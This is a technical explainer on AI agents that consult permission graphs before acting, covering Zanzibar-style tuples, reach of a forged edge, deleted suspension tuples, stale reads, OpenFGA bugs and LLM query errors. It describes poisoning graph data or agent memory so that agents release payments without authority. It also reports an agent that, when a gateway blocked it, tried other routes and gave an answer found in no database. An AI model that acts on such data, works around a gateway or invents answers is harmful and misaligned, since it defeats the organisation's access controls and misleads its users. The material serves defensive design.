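# Permission decisions that AI agents take from graph databases, and how false graph data leads to unauthorised actions

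## Why permissions are kept in graphs and why agents consult them

Access control is the part of computer security that determines which people and programs may take which actions, such as opening a personnel file or releasing a payment. A growing number of organisations keep the data for these decisions in a graph database, which stores people, teams, software and documents, and the relationships between them, such as "is a member of" or "owns". AI agents have begun to query these graphs before they act, so an error in the graph can lead to an unauthorised action. For example, if someone adds a false relationship that puts a support clerk in the treasury team, an agent can read the graph correctly, conclude that the clerk may approve a payment, and send the money with its own credentials.

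A knowledge graph is a database that stores things as nodes and the relationships between them as edges. Every edge has a type, and both nodes and edges can have properties, such as a job title or an expiry date. A permission graph is a knowledge graph whose relationships an organisation uses to decide who may do what.

Suppose a company has a support team of 40 people, including Dana, and a treasury team that includes Omar. Treasury may approve payments on three accounts, which hold 200 open payments between them. The company's permission graph has a node for each person, team, account and payment. One edge makes Omar a member of treasury, three edges give treasury the right to approve payments on the accounts, and an edge links each payment to its account. Before a payments agent releases money, it runs a traversal, which is a search for a path through the graph from a person to the payment.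 Omar may approve any of the 200 payments because a path runs from him through treasury and an account to each one. The traversal finds no path for Dana or the other 39 people in support, because their team has no approval rights.

Graphs are attractive partly because they need fewer entries than a flat list of permissions. A flat list needs one entry for each treasury member and payment, or 2,000 entries for a team of ten and 200 payments. The graph needs ten memberships, three approval edges and 200 edges between payments and accounts, which are already in the company's records. When Omar changes jobs, an administrator deletes one edge instead of 200 entries. This also means that a single membership edge gives a person authority over 200 payments.

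### Agents, tools and gateways

A large language model on its own produces text. An LLM agent is a program in which such a model chooses and calls outside software to carry out a task. Each request to that software is a tool call. Both the query to the permission graph and the instruction that releases the money are tool calls.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to files, databases and other software. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported more than 400 million monthly downloads of the standard's developer kits, a fourfold rise within the year. Downloads are a loose measure of use, since automated builds fetch the same package repeatedly, but the standard is plainly widespread.

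The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them automatically, based on the context and the user's prompts. So if the permission graph is just one of the agent's tools, the model may choose whether to query it. A company that wants permissions checked every time has to put the check where the model cannot skip it.

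Security engineers have standard names for the parts of such a check. NIST's *Glossary*, from the US standards agency, defines a policy decision point as the component that computes an access decision by evaluating the applicable policies. The policy enforcement point applies that decision when a request arrives. NIST calls whatever supplies the facts for the decision a policy information point. In the payments company, a gateway in front of the payment system would be the enforcement point, a rules engine would be the decision point, and the permission graph would be the policy information point. A false relationship in the graph corrupts only the facts, so the engine and the gateway still work as designed.

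*Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) specifies the messages that pass between gateway and engine. A request must name a subject, an action and a resource (Omar, approve, a particular payment) and may add context such as the time of day. The engine replies true or false, and the gateway must not allow the request if the reply is false. If an individual evaluation hits an error, the decision defaults to false. Giving reasons is optional, and the standard does not cover how the engine works internally, so a "true" based on a false edge in the graph can look the same as any other "true".

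The OpenID Foundation's *AuthZEN Working Group* page lists a draft that translates MCP messages into AuthZEN authorisation requests, so that a gateway can check a tool call down to its parameters. For a payments agent, that could mean checking the account number as well as the tool's name.

### From role lists to relationships

The older method is role-based access control, in which an administrator defines a role such as "payments clerk", attaches permissions to it and assigns people to it. This works well while roles are few. In *Architecting Trusted Agents*, a session hosted by the graph database company Neo4j, Alex Babeanu of the identity firm IndyKite says that each new application tends to bring its own roles because the existing ones rarely fit, and the people who created the old ones tend to leave. He says many organisations end up with more roles than employees, a problem known as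 role explosion. Babeanu adds that the original 1992 paper on role-based access control described users, roles and permissions as a graph, and that companies lost sight of the graph when they moved the data into directories and application code.

Relationship-based access control (ReBAC) grants access when a specified path of relationships links the requester to the resource. This is useful when groups or resources are nested. If a team sits inside a department, for example, a permission granted to the department also reaches the team's members. *AI Agent Authorization*, a guide to the open-source authorisation engine OpenFGA, describes a user who grants an agent access to a workspace containing documents, some of which come from other workspaces. To express this with roles, an administrator would need separate role definitions for individual resources. In a graph, the user's grant adds one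 edge, and access to the documents follows from edges that already exist.

Agents also raise the problem of acting for somebody else. If an agent logs in as Omar, it can do everything Omar can do, and nobody can revoke its access without also revoking his. OpenFGA instead gives the agent its own node and an explicit edge recording that it can act on a user's behalf, so deleting the edge ends the delegation without affecting the user's own access. OpenFGA's *Authorization for Agents* warns that agents without fine-grained limits often run on broad credentials and can access more than they should. Babeanu worries that someone with a harmless role in one system and an administrator role in another gains the combined access of both once a single agent works across them.

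Much of the case for keeping permissions in graphs comes from companies that sell graph products, and some of it is weaker than it looks. AuthZed's *Policy Engines Don't Work for AI Authorization. Here's Why* (2026) compares the firm's own product, SpiceDB, with Amazon's policy engine Cedar on a photo-sharing example. By AuthZed's count, Cedar needs 57 lines to describe a user, some groups, a photo and an account owner, plus 131 lines of schema, while SpiceDB needs 20 lines. But the 20 lines only declare types of object and contain no users or photos. As printed, they also don't connect user groups to photos, so nobody could see a photo by belonging to a group, which the example was meant to allow.

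AuthZed's better argument is that a relationship system stores the relationships itself. A policy engine may evaluate a rule in microseconds, but somebody must first collect the relevant relationships and send them with the request, and those relationships may have changed in the meantime. AuthZed concedes that policy engines suit cases where the request already contains all the necessary data, such as a web filter that checks an address and a URL.

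The structural argument seems sound insofar as any company can check it by counting its own roles and entries. The vendors support it with demonstrations and code samples, but not with a count of wrongly granted permissions before and after a move to graphs. Buyers are still interested. Fortune (2025) reported that the software company ServiceNow had agreed to buy Veza and was particularly impressed by Veza's "Access Graph", which maps the access privileges of people, devices and AI agents.

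Agents depend on graphs in three ways. In engine-decided access, a deterministic engine traverses the graph and the agent must follow the result. In agent-decided access, the agent queries the graph and judges for itself whether an action is allowed. In memory-based access, the agent reads a fact such as "Omar is the approver" from a shared memory graph and acts on it.

### Engine-decided access

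Suppose the payments agent tries to release a payment on Omar's approval. The gateway intercepts the call, the engine finds the path from Omar to the payment, and the payment goes through. If the approval came from Dana, the engine finds no path and the gateway blocks the call, regardless of the language model's conclusions about Dana.

IndyKite demonstrated a working system in the Neo4j session, with a graph of an insurance company's customers, households, vehicles and policies, and a gateway in front of every agent and tool. Its rules require that a path exists in the graph and that attributes such as the time of day or the contents of an access token meet certain conditions. Agents are nodes in the same graph as people, so the engine can authorise the whole chain of a user working through a particular agent. It can also refuse an agent a list that the same user may see in the ordinary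 web application. The graph can also record which agents may call which others. In one of Babeanu's illustrations, an agent with permission to use a single MCP server tries to call another agent, and the gateway stops it because no path exists.

The agent in the demonstration also uses the graph to find explanations. When a support employee wants to know why a customer cannot see the premium on a home insurance policy, the agent follows the relationships in the graph and finds that the policy belongs to the customer's spouse. The engine uses the same graph to control what the agent may reach.

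Babeanu's design rule is that because the agent is clever, the guard must be simple, with deterministic rules and no second AI controlling the agent. The demonstration shows that a gateway can control access but cannot make the agent's statements true. When a customer tried to reach the company's Google Drive through the assistant, the gateway blocked the attempt. The agent then tried other routes and gave an answer that was not in any database.

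This is a vendor's demonstration under favourable conditions, in which nobody tampers with the graph. IndyKite's graph also appears to be in real use, since Neo4j names the manufacturers Rockwell Automation and PACCAR among the companies that use it to help govern how agents access data.

### Agent-decided access

In the payments company, this version has no separate engine to check permissions before money moves. The agent queries the graph for the edges around Omar, treasury and the accounts, and the language model decides whether those edges grant permission. How reliably models make that judgement has to be measured. Companies already sell products that come close to this arrangement.

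The clearest example is Paladin, which the access-management firm Opal Security launched in March 2026 as a reviewer with its own identity and "decision authority". In *New in Opal*, Mehta announced its general availability for cloud customers that August. Paladin runs on Anthropic's models by default, according to Opal Security's documentation. When an employee requests access to a system, Paladin considers who the requester is, how sensitive the access is, whether the need is corroborated, and whether narrower access would do. It then approves the request, denies it, or leaves it open for a human. As Opal Security explains in its guide to access requests, a customer can make Paladin the sole reviewer at a stage, and if that stage is the last one, Paladin's approval grants the access.

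According to the guide, Paladin treats Slack messages and free-text fields as context, never as proof, because anyone could have written them. A runbook that names someone as pre-approved is not enough either. Paladin bases its decisions on Opal's own data, including group memberships, role assignments and ownership, which the guide treats as "ground truth". This is a sensible defence against persuasive messages, but it makes the decision depend entirely on the kind of data that a false relationship would corrupt.

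A customer's written policy can make Paladin stricter but never more permissive, and if a rule would approve administrator-level access below the built-in thresholds, the request goes to a human instead. Opal also sells a deterministic alternative, OpalScript, for fixed rules. Paladin's model still exercises judgement. Mukherjee's *Introducing Paladin* describes a first version that inferred a resource's sensitivity partly from its name, so it scrutinised "prod-payments-db" more closely than "dev-sandbox-test".

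Paladin decides whether somebody else should get access, whereas the payments agent would be judging its own next action. In both cases, a language model uses graph data to make a yes-or-no decision with practical effect.

Commercial demand for such products comes from the growing number of non-human identities. Graviet, in *Paladin*, reports that agent and other non-human identities on Opal's platform grew by 2,300 percent in twelve months, that 90 percent of their access went unreviewed, and that only 3.8 percent of the identities had any description. These are a seller's figures about its own customers, but human reviewers probably cannot keep up.

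Other products play a more advisory role. Veza (2026) announced agents that use Claude models to query its Access Graph in plain English and help people review access. Microsoft's Access Review Agent based its approve-or-deny recommendations on a deterministic score. The language model only explained the score, and a human made the final decision. Despite its name, the product is closer to engine-decided access. Microsoft chose not to take it beyond preview, citing customer feedback, and scheduled its removal for 27 March 2026.

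### Memory-based access

Some agents keep their own graph as memory. The *Knowledge Graph Memory Server* is a basic, freely available example that works through MCP and lets Claude remember things about a user between chats. It stores entities (a person, an organisation, an event), directed relations between them, and observations, short pieces of text attached to an entity, such as "Speaks fluent Spanish". Archestra's *Model Context Protocol Servers* catalogues such tools and reproduces a suggested prompt for this one. The prompt instructs the model to create entities for recurring people and organisations, connect them with relations and store facts about them whenever a conversation yields new information.

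Nothing in that design concerns permissions, and there is no publicly known product in which an agent takes its list of approvers from such a memory. But a memory like this could easily come to be used that way. If Omar mentions in a chat that treasury has put Omar in charge of approvals, an agent following the prompt would store that as a relation. A payments agent with access to the same memory could later retrieve "Omar is the approver" and release a payment on that basis. The statement is true in the untampered company, but it entered the graph because someone said it in a conversation, and no administrator or personnel system confirmed it.

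## How a graph query produces an allow or a deny

When an engine makes the decision, it runs a search with fixed rules, so anyone can follow the search edge by edge and calculate what one false edge would change. The best-known engine is Zanzibar, which Google built to hold the permissions for Drive, Calendar, YouTube, Photos and Google Cloud. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Cáceres et al., 2019) reports that the system stored more than two trillion permission entries and served over ten million queries a second. OpenFGA implements the same core operations on ordinary databases such as PostgreSQL (OpenFGA, *What is Google Zanzibar?*).

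### Tuples, rules and groups

Zanzibar stores each relationship as a relation tuple, a short record of the form `object#relation@user`. A tuple is an edge of the permission graph written as text. Four of the payments company's tuples would look like this, in slightly simplified notation:

```
team:treasury#member@omar
team:support#member@dana
account:operating#approver@team:treasury#member
payment:117#account@account:operating
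```

The tuple for the operating account has a group after the @ sign, "every member of treasury", whereas the membership tuples have a person there. A group can appear wherever a person can, so one team can also contain another.

The engine derives Omar's permission to approve payment 117 from a rule that an administrator writes once for all payments. No tuple records the permission itself. In Zanzibar, a rule can make one relation imply another on the same object, so that every editor of a document is also a viewer. It can also follow a link to a different object, so that anyone who can view a folder can view the documents inside it. Administrators can combine these conditions with "or", "and" and "but not". The payments rule only needs to follow the link from a payment to its account, so that anyone who is an approver on the account may approve the payment.

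Written out for a person x and a payment p, the rule is:

```
may_approve(x, p)  if  p belongs to some account a, and approver(x, a)

approver(x, a)     if  a tuple names x as an approver of a,
                   or  a tuple names the members of some team t
                       as approvers of a, and member(x, t)

member(x, t)       if  a tuple puts x in t,
                   or  a tuple puts the members of some team s
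                       in t, and member(x, s)
```

Nothing else grants permission. The definition of "member" refers to itself, so the engine can handle teams inside teams. If treasury contained a night-shift team, the engine would run the same test on that team.

Some agent platforms already describe their parts this way. CNOE's *Contract* (2026), a specification for one such platform, lists agents, MCP servers, tools and knowledge bases as resources. Its subjects include team members, team administrators, service accounts and the members of a Slack channel. If a tool's permission names a channel, the right to use the tool depends on who is in that channel.

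### The check for Omar and Dana

Suppose the payments agent tries to release payment 117 on Omar's approval. The engine looks up the payment's account, which is the operating account, and then looks for that account's approvers. No tuple lists Omar as an approver, but one lists the members of treasury, so the engine checks whether Omar is a member. It finds a tuple that lists him as one and returns "allow".

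For Dana, the engine takes the same steps until it reaches treasury. No tuple puts her in that team, and treasury contains no other team that she might belong to. With nothing left to search, the engine returns "deny". It never checks her membership of support, because it searches back from the payment towards the person.

A check allows an action if any path succeeds and denies it only if every path fails. Pang and colleagues report that, to save time, Zanzibar evaluates the branches of a check in parallel and cancels the rest as soon as one result settles the answer. Under this rule, Dana is denied because an edge is missing. Nothing in the graph forbids her to approve payments, so a single new edge that completes a path would reverse the decision.

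Following groups one level at a time gets slow when they are deeply nested or contain many other groups. For these cases, Google keeps an index called Leopard, which lists all the groups underneath each group. To test whether Omar is in treasury, Leopard checks whether any group he directly belongs to is among the groups that make up treasury.

Derived permissions are hard to audit by eye. Zanzibar's "read" call returns stored tuples without applying the rules, so an administrator who used it to list the approvers of payment 117 would find none. Someone who inspects only the stored tuples could also miss that a harmless-looking link between two teams lets people approve payments. The separate "expand" call applies the rules and returns a tree of the people and groups behind a permission.

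### Conditions on the path

A path alone can be too blunt a test. Treasury may want Omar to approve payments only during office hours, or only up to a certain amount. IndyKite's insurance rules worked this way, and Babeanu, in the session hosted by Neo4j, calls the approach knowledge-based access control. Such a policy has the form:

```
allow(x, p, request)  if  a path of the required kind links x to p,
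                      and every condition holds for that path
                          and that request
```

In Neo4j's query language, Cypher, a developer writes the path as a pattern of nodes and edges, and the conditions as a filter. OpenFGA also supports conditions, although the Zanzibar paper describes no equivalent.

Suppose the company lets Omar approve a payment only if it is under $10,000, the time is between 9:00 and 17:00, and his membership of treasury has not expired. He can then approve a $4,000 payment at 10:00 but not at 23:00. The path exists in both cases, but the 23:00 request fails the time condition.

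Conditions offer only limited protection against false data. If someone falsely adds Dana to treasury, she passes the office-hours test as easily as Omar does. A condition stops her only if it depends on something the false edge did not supply, such as a job code in an access token from a separate login system. Some conditions also depend on properties in the graph, so anyone who can change the $10,000 limit to $100,000 or postpone an expiry date can widen access without adding an edge.

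### How far one false relationship reaches

Edges can be drawn in the direction that access flows, from person to team to account to payment. The number of permissions created by a new edge from node u to node v then depends on which nodes lead to u and which can be reached from v.

If person x can reach payment p only after this change, every path from x to p must use the new edge. The part of the path before the edge shows that x could already reach u. The part after it shows that p was already reachable from v. (If the graph has loops and the path uses the edge several times, take the part before the first use and the part after the last.) Every new permission therefore pairs someone upstream of u with something downstream of v:

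```
new permissions  ≤  (people who reach u) × (payments reachable from v)
```

In the payments company, 40 people can reach the support node, and 200 payments can be reached from treasury. An edge that nests support inside treasury connects each of these people to each payment, creating 40 × 200 = 8,000 new person-payment pairs. The table compares this edge with two smaller changes, assuming that one of the three accounts holds 70 of the payments.

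| False edge | People who gain access | Payments each can approve | New pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana becomes a member of treasury | 1 | 200 | 200 |
| Support becomes an approver on the 70-payment account | 40 | 70 | 2,800 |
| Support becomes part of treasury | 40 | 200 | 8,000 |

A treasury team of ten has only 2,000 legitimate pairs, so one false edge would now account for four-fifths of the approval rights in the company. A forger would have to add 8,000 entries to a flat list to get the same result. Each new payment on one of the accounts would also add another 40 false pairs without any further forgery.

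The formula gives an upper limit. If five people in support already belonged to treasury, they would gain nothing and the total would fall to 7,000. Conditions can lower the total further. The edge must also be of a type that the rule follows. An edge recording that support shares an office with treasury would create no permissions.

Google's experience suggests that multiplication on this scale is ordinary. Pang and colleagues report that adding or deleting a single tuple can produce tens of thousands of updates to the Leopard index. Those updates mostly concern which groups contain which others, so they are not a count of permissions. But they multiply in the same way, because a new link between two groups connects everything above it with everything below it.

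### When a deletion grants access

Under the current payments rule, adding a tuple can turn a deny into an allow, but never the reverse. The engine allows Omar's request because a few tuples together satisfy the rule, and adding another leaves those in place. The same holds for any rule that uses only "or", "and" and links between objects. Deleting an edge under such a rule can remove access but never grant it, so an attacker who can only delete edges could stop treasury from paying anyone but could not get a payment approved.

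An exclusion breaks this pattern. Suppose the company adds "unless suspended":

```
may_approve_now(x, p)  if  may_approve(x, p)
                       and no tuple marks x as suspended
```

Omar is under investigation, and an administrator has suspended him. He is still a member of treasury, so the graph contains a path from him to payment 117, but the engine denies his request because the rule excludes suspended users. If someone deletes the suspension tuple, the engine allows Omar's next request. Every remaining edge is true, so checking each one would not reveal the deletion.

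Rules of this kind are common because companies need them. OpenFGA's *Blocklists* shows how to stop a user from opening a document that someone has already shared with them. In a similar tutorial from Auth0 FGA, a developer adds a "blocked" relation to documents, excludes blocked users from the definition of "editor", and then blocks a user called Carl. If Carl still has his original grant, only that one blocking tuple prevents him from editing.

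The reach formula also applies to these deletions. If a suspension covers a team of 12 contractors inside treasury, deleting it restores 12 × 200 = 2,400 pairs. Adding a false suspension locks people out.

An exclusion can fail without an attacker. If suspensions come from the personnel system and the nightly import breaks, new suspensions never reach the graph and the engine treats those people as in good standing. A policy can avoid this by requiring a positive fact, such as an "active employee" edge that the personnel system renews every day, so that missing data leads to a deny. But a broken import then stops the whole treasury team from working, and some companies will prefer the risk of missing a suspension. Someone who can write to the graph could also forge the "active employee" edge, so this requirement protects against lost data much better than against false data.

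### Stale reads

A query can return the wrong answer even when the graph is accurate and complete, because large systems often read from copies that are slightly out of date. Pang and colleagues call this the "new enemy" problem. In one of their examples, Alice removes Bob from a document's access list and then asks Charlie to add new text. If a server checks Bob against an old copy of the list, he can read the new text.

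At the payments company, an administrator might remove Omar from treasury shortly before a colleague changes the bank details on payment 117. A server with an old copy of the graph would still find Omar's path, and he could approve a payment to an account he was never supposed to deal with.

Zanzibar prevents this with timestamps and tokens. Its database timestamps every change, and if one change led to another, the first has the earlier timestamp. When the colleague saves the new bank details, the payments application obtains a consistency token, which Google calls a zookie, and stores it with the payment. The token encodes a time T. Later checks on payment 117 include the token, and Zanzibar must answer them from a snapshot of the graph taken at T or later. Omar's removal happened before T, so the snapshot includes it and the engine returns "deny".

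This approach is fast because most checks can still use a nearby copy. Pang and colleagues found that checks with tokens more than ten seconds old, which a local server can usually answer, were about a hundred times as common as checks with newer tokens.

The guarantee has a gap that matters for payments. A token records only when the payment last changed. If nobody edits payment 117 after Omar's removal from treasury, its token is older than the removal, and Zanzibar may use a snapshot in which he still belongs to the group. With documents this does little harm, because Bob could have read the old text before he lost access, but releasing a payment has new consequences. Zanzibar has a stricter check for changes to content, which always uses the latest snapshot, and a payments gateway should use an equivalent check.

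SpiceDB makes a similar trade-off. By default it answers from a recent snapshot, which can lag behind the latest data. AuthZed's *Read-After-Write Consistency* explains that the main setting behind this lag is five seconds, although other settings can lengthen it. Developers can instead pass a token or request a fully consistent answer, which is slower and puts more load on the database. AuthZed recommends tokens for most applications and suggests full consistency for low-volume administrative work where correctness matters more than speed. Releasing money seems to belong in that category, especially for an agent, which could release many payments from a queue in five seconds.

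Tokens also create work for developers, who have to store them and pass them along. The *Consistency model* of Project Kessel, another open-source authorisation project, describes a mode in which the service looks up the token itself, so the answer reflects at least the last committed state of the resource. The project recommends this mode for critical access decisions.

OpenFGA has no tokens yet. It does not cache answers unless an operator turns caching on, and without caching every check reads the current data. With caching on, permission changes do not affect checks until the cached results expire, as Aguiar's *Query Consistency Options in OpenFGA* notes. A developer can bypass the cache for an individual check, but this is slower. OpenFGA's *Query Consistency Modes* suggests comparing the time since a resource last changed with the lifetime of the cache, so that only checks on recently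 changed resources bypass it. The sample code reverses the two branches. It uses the cache when the resource has just changed and bypasses it when the resource has been stable for a while, so a developer who copied it would get stale answers about recently changed resources.

### Engine faults with true data

An engine can also have bugs. OpenFGA is a useful example because its maintainers publish the flaws they fix. Each flaw below has a CVE number (the standard identifier for a publicly disclosed vulnerability) or a GitHub advisory number.

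CVE-2025-55213 affected versions 1.9.3 and 1.9.4, both released in 2025. According to *GHSA-mgh9-4mwp-fg55* (2025), an entry in the OSV database of open-source vulnerabilities, checks could return wrong results when they relied on a relation that accepted more than one group of the same type. A company would have such a relation if, for example, it let both the members and the administrators of a team approve payments. The advisory's workaround was to go back to version 1.9.2 and switch off an experimental setting for optimising checks, which suggests that a shortcut in the search caused the error. Version 1.9.5 fixed it.

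GCVE's *OpenFGA Authorization Bypass (Check)* (2025) records two severity scores for the flaw, 5.8 out of 10 from GitHub and 9.8 from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). GitHub and NVD used different versions of the scoring system. GitHub also assumed that the attacker had some existing access and that the harm fell on systems that rely on OpenFGA, while NVD assumed an attacker with no access. GitHub's assumptions fit a permission engine better, because wrongly allowing a payment does not harm the engine itself. The record also shows that the US cybersecurity agency CISA knew of no exploitation, but CISA made that entry 26 minutes after publication, so it is weak evidence that nobody exploited the flaw later.

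NVD's *CVE-2026-24851 Detail* describes a flaw in OpenFGA versions 1.8.5 to 1.11.2 that affected relations that could be granted both to everyone and to specific users. One object had to have both a public grant and a grant to a specific user for the same relation. That user also had to have a specific grant on another object whose ID came later in alphabetical order. Alphabetical order has nothing to do with who should have access, so the fault probably lay in how the engine processed its sorted records. The check could go wrong even if every tuple was true. OpenFGA fixed the flaw in version 1.11.3, and NVD published its entry in February 2026.

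CVE-2026-41131 was a caching flaw in OpenFGA. An engine stores each cached answer under a key that is supposed to identify the request. If the company limits Omar to payments under $10,000, a request for $900 and a request for $90,000 need different keys because the answers differ. MITRE's *OpenFGA has Improper Policy Enforcement* (2026) reports that in versions before 1.14.1, two different requests could get the same key if the model used conditions and caching was on. The engine could then reuse the answer to one request for the other. This is worse than staleness because the reused answer may never have been correct for the second request.

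Cache-key errors recurred. OSV's *GHSA-h6c8-cww8-35hf* (2026) describes one from March 2026 with the same preconditions, which OpenFGA fixed in version 1.13.1. CVE-2026-41131 followed in April. OSV's *GHSA-8396-jffm-qx4w* (2026) describes another from June, in the caches for intermediate database results. Three such advisories in eleven weeks suggest that building a unique key for every request is difficult. A payments gateway with modest traffic can avoid both these errors and stale answers by leaving the cache off.

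Exclusions and cycles have also caused errors. GitLab's *CVE-2024-31452* (2024) reported a bypass in models that used "but not" or "and" and had cyclic relationships, as when two teams each contain the other. OSV (2025) described wrong answers caused by cycles combined with caching. According to *Openfga*, from the third-party tracker vuln.today, in September 2026 OpenFGA fixed a flaw in the call that lists everyone with access to an object. For certain rules, the list could include a user whom an exclusion should have removed. The ordinary check still answered correctly in the maintainers' tests, so an agent that fetched a list of approvers could have accepted someone the check would have refused.

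In the simplest of these errors, the system confuses two users' names. OSV's *CVE-2026-55170* (2026) explains that before version 1.18.0, OpenFGA could treat "user:Alice" and "user:alice" as the same user if it stored its data in MySQL. If a company gave those names to two different people, one could receive the other's permissions. The advisory rates the flaw as low severity, and many companies avoid it because they already ignore capital letters in usernames.

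The tracker lists 24 OpenFGA vulnerabilities since October 2022, some of which only let an attacker overload the service. The list is weak evidence of whether OpenFGA is less reliable than its competitors, because an open project with active outside researchers will publish more flaws than a closed product that they cannot inspect.

After an unauthorised payment, a company can separate these faults from false data by rerunning the check on a patched engine, with the cache off, against the graph as it stood at the moment of the decision. Zanzibar makes this possible for a limited period by keeping old versions of its tuples. If the second run returns "deny", the original allow probably came from a stale copy, a cached answer or a bug. If it returns "allow" again, either the rule is wrong or the graph did contain the path, in which case the company has to find out who put it there.

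## What changes when a language model makes the decision

In agent-decided access, a language model replaces the engine's fixed search with three steps. It turns a question such as "may Dana approve payment 117?" into a graph query, reads the rows the database returns, and judges whether they amount to permission. The model can make a mistake at each step even when every edge in the graph is true.

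### Errors in the query

In Cypher, a correct query for Dana could look like this:

```
MATCH (:Person {name: 'Dana'})-[:MEMBER_OF]->(t:Team)
      -[:APPROVES]->(:Account)<-[:ON_ACCOUNT]-(:Payment {id: 117})
RETURN t.name
```

It looks for a team that Dana belongs to and that may approve payments on the right account. No such team exists, so the database returns no rows. But a model could also write this:

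```
MATCH (:Person {name: 'Dana'})-[:MEMBER_OF]->(:Team),
      (t:Team)-[:APPROVES]->(:Account)<-[:ON_ACCOUNT]-(:Payment {id: 117})
RETURN t.name
```

The second query doesn't require the two teams to be the same. Dana belongs to the support team, and the treasury team may approve the payment, so the database returns "treasury". An agent could easily take that row as proof that Dana may approve the payment. *CypherGuard* (Chen and Ozsoy, 2026) lists this missing condition among the recurring faults in model-written queries.

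A query can also follow an edge the wrong way. If treasury is part of the finance department, everyone in treasury counts as a member of finance, but a query that reverses the "part of" edge would treat everyone in finance as a member of treasury. Other queries stop too early. If the facilities team may approve payments on one small account, a query that checks only whether someone belongs to a team with approval rights would let facilities staff approve payment 117 as well. Stopping early can also wrongly deny a request, for example when a query looks only for direct members of treasury and misses the night-shift team inside it.

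Chen and Ozsoy measured how often models get such queries wrong, using 2,348 questions about seven graphs on subjects such as films, companies and basketball. Given only the question and a description of the graph, GPT-5.4-mini returned the right result for 63.4 percent of questions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 71.8 percent. About 93.5 percent of GPT-5.4-mini's queries ran without an error message, so for roughly 30 percent of the questions it returned a wrong result and nothing alerted the user.

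Larger models do better. Cazzaro, Lennon and Quattoni (2026), in *Achieving Precise Text-To-Cypher Via Grounded Knowledge Graph Data Generation*, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on four benchmarks covering 19 graphs. Both models averaged about 78.5 percent. They scored 88 to 89 percent on the questions that Chen and Ozsoy used and 63 to 71 percent on the two hardest benchmarks. These scores give partial credit for partly correct results, so they can't be compared directly with the lower figures. The models also answered without reasoning first, which probably lowered their scores.

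Cazzaro and colleagues reasonably removed every question whose correct result was empty, but a denial normally appears as an empty result, so the scores don't show how models handle denials. Longer paths also seem to be harder, and the path from Omar to payment 117 has four nodes. In an error analysis of the researchers' own fine-tuned models, 20 percent of queries with one node contained errors, compared with 40 percent of those with five.

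Chen and Ozsoy's repair system, CypherGuard, raised the two models' scores to 88.5 and 94.7 percent. The gains were smaller on a second dataset, where the better model reached only 62.5 percent. The most useful component was a loop that treats an empty result as a sign of a faulty query. It reverses the arrows in the query, runs it again, and keeps the reversed version if it returns any rows. This works well for questions about films because those questions usually have an answer.

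In a permission check, the same loop could turn a correct deny into an allow. Suppose an edge records that Dana has delegated her authority to Omar while she is on holiday, and an agent asks whether Omar has delegated his authority to Dana. The correct query finds nothing, but if the loop then reverses it, the new query finds the edge from Dana to Omar and returns a row that appears to confirm the delegation. CypherGuard also searches for similar names when a name is missing from the graph, so a request from an unknown "Omar Li" could become a query about Omar. A company that adds an off-the-shelf repair tool to its payments agent should check what the tool does with empty results.

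Unlike questions about films, permission questions take the same form every time, so a developer can write one query, test it, and let the model fill in only the person and the payment. This should remove most of the errors above, but the model still has to interpret the rows the query returns.

### Errors in reading the result

An empty query result can mean either deny or allow, so the model has to keep track of which kind of query it ran. If the agent searches for a path from Dana to payment 117, no rows means deny. If it checks whether anyone has suspended Omar, no rows means that he can go ahead.

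The agent also has to check whether its query could have found anything. Chen and Ozsoy point out that a query that uses an undeclared relationship type still runs and silently returns no data. Suppose the company records suspensions with an edge called SUSPENDED and the model searches for one called BLOCKED. The database returns nothing, and the agent treats Omar as being in good standing.

Truncated results cause a similar problem. *Euclid-MCP* (Bogliolo, 2026) describes a tool that lets a model pass facts and a question to a logic engine. The tool returns at most five solutions by default. If Omar were sixth on a list of suspended people, an agent that asked such a tool for the whole list could receive only the first five names and let him approve a payment.

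The model can also overlook a condition or never receive it. The correct query above returns only the team's name, so the row still contains "treasury" even if Omar's membership expired last week. One of CypherGuard's rules treats comparing membership dates with today's date as a fault. That may suit a benchmark based on old data, but a permission check has to make that comparison.

Bogliolo's design avoids some of these errors by letting the model write the query while the engine draws the conclusion. One test used 1,053 facts about 1,000 invented users, their roles and their permissions. Working alone, a small model and a very large one each answered two of five questions correctly. The small model with the engine answered all five. With only 5 to 15 facts, every set-up answered all the questions correctly.

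The large test is weak evidence of how well a model judges rows that it has actually received. The unaided models received an average of about 400 tokens (word fragments) of input, far too little to list 1,053 facts, so they probably never saw most of the data. Three of the five questions concerned a single user's permission, and both mistakes on these were wrong denials. The result does support letting software do the counting and searching.

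### Judging requests against a rule

Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) tested that judgement more directly in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*. They gave language models 587 access policies written for Amazon's cloud service and had them predict the outcome of 20 requests for each policy, half of which the policy allowed. The reasoning models scored between 59.1 and 67.9 percent, compared with about 50 percent for guessing.

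The same models described the policies fluently. When a model explained a policy, rebuilt it from the explanation and explained the rebuilt version, the two explanations were 91 to 96 percent similar on an automated measure. So a convincing reason is poor evidence that an access decision is correct. Amazon's policies contain wildcards and exceptions, so they are harder to interpret than the path from Omar to a payment. Newer models may well do better.

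A common suggestion is to have a second model check the first. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) tested this with questions to ordinary databases, each of which had four roles with different access to its tables and columns. The study compared a single model that decided whether to answer with a pair in which one model wrote the query and the other checked it against the role's permissions. On the study's two datasets, GPT-4o-mini working alone allowed 29 and 24 percent of the requests it should have refused. With the separate check, these figures fell to 14 and 5 percent.

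The check didn't always reduce the number of wrongly allowed requests. With a small version of DeepSeek-R1, these rose from 8 to 13 percent on the first dataset, although the system refused fewer legitimate requests. Across the four models tested without worked examples, the two-step version still allowed between 5 and 16 percent of forbidden requests. These were small or older models, and longer policies made all the systems less reliable. The researchers treated the permissions they supplied as true and did not test false ones.

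*LLMAC* (Zisad, 2026) reports the best headline figure, 98.5 percent accuracy, for the small model Mistral 7B, which Zisad trained to make access decisions for a homework system. Seven policies govern who may submit, review and grade work. For example, only the author may submit a piece of homework, and nobody may grade it until it has two reviews. Zisad generated 10,000 artificial records and trained the model on a tenth of them. For comparison, role-based control reached 14.5 percent accuracy, attribute-based control 58.5 percent and ownership-based control 27.5 percent.

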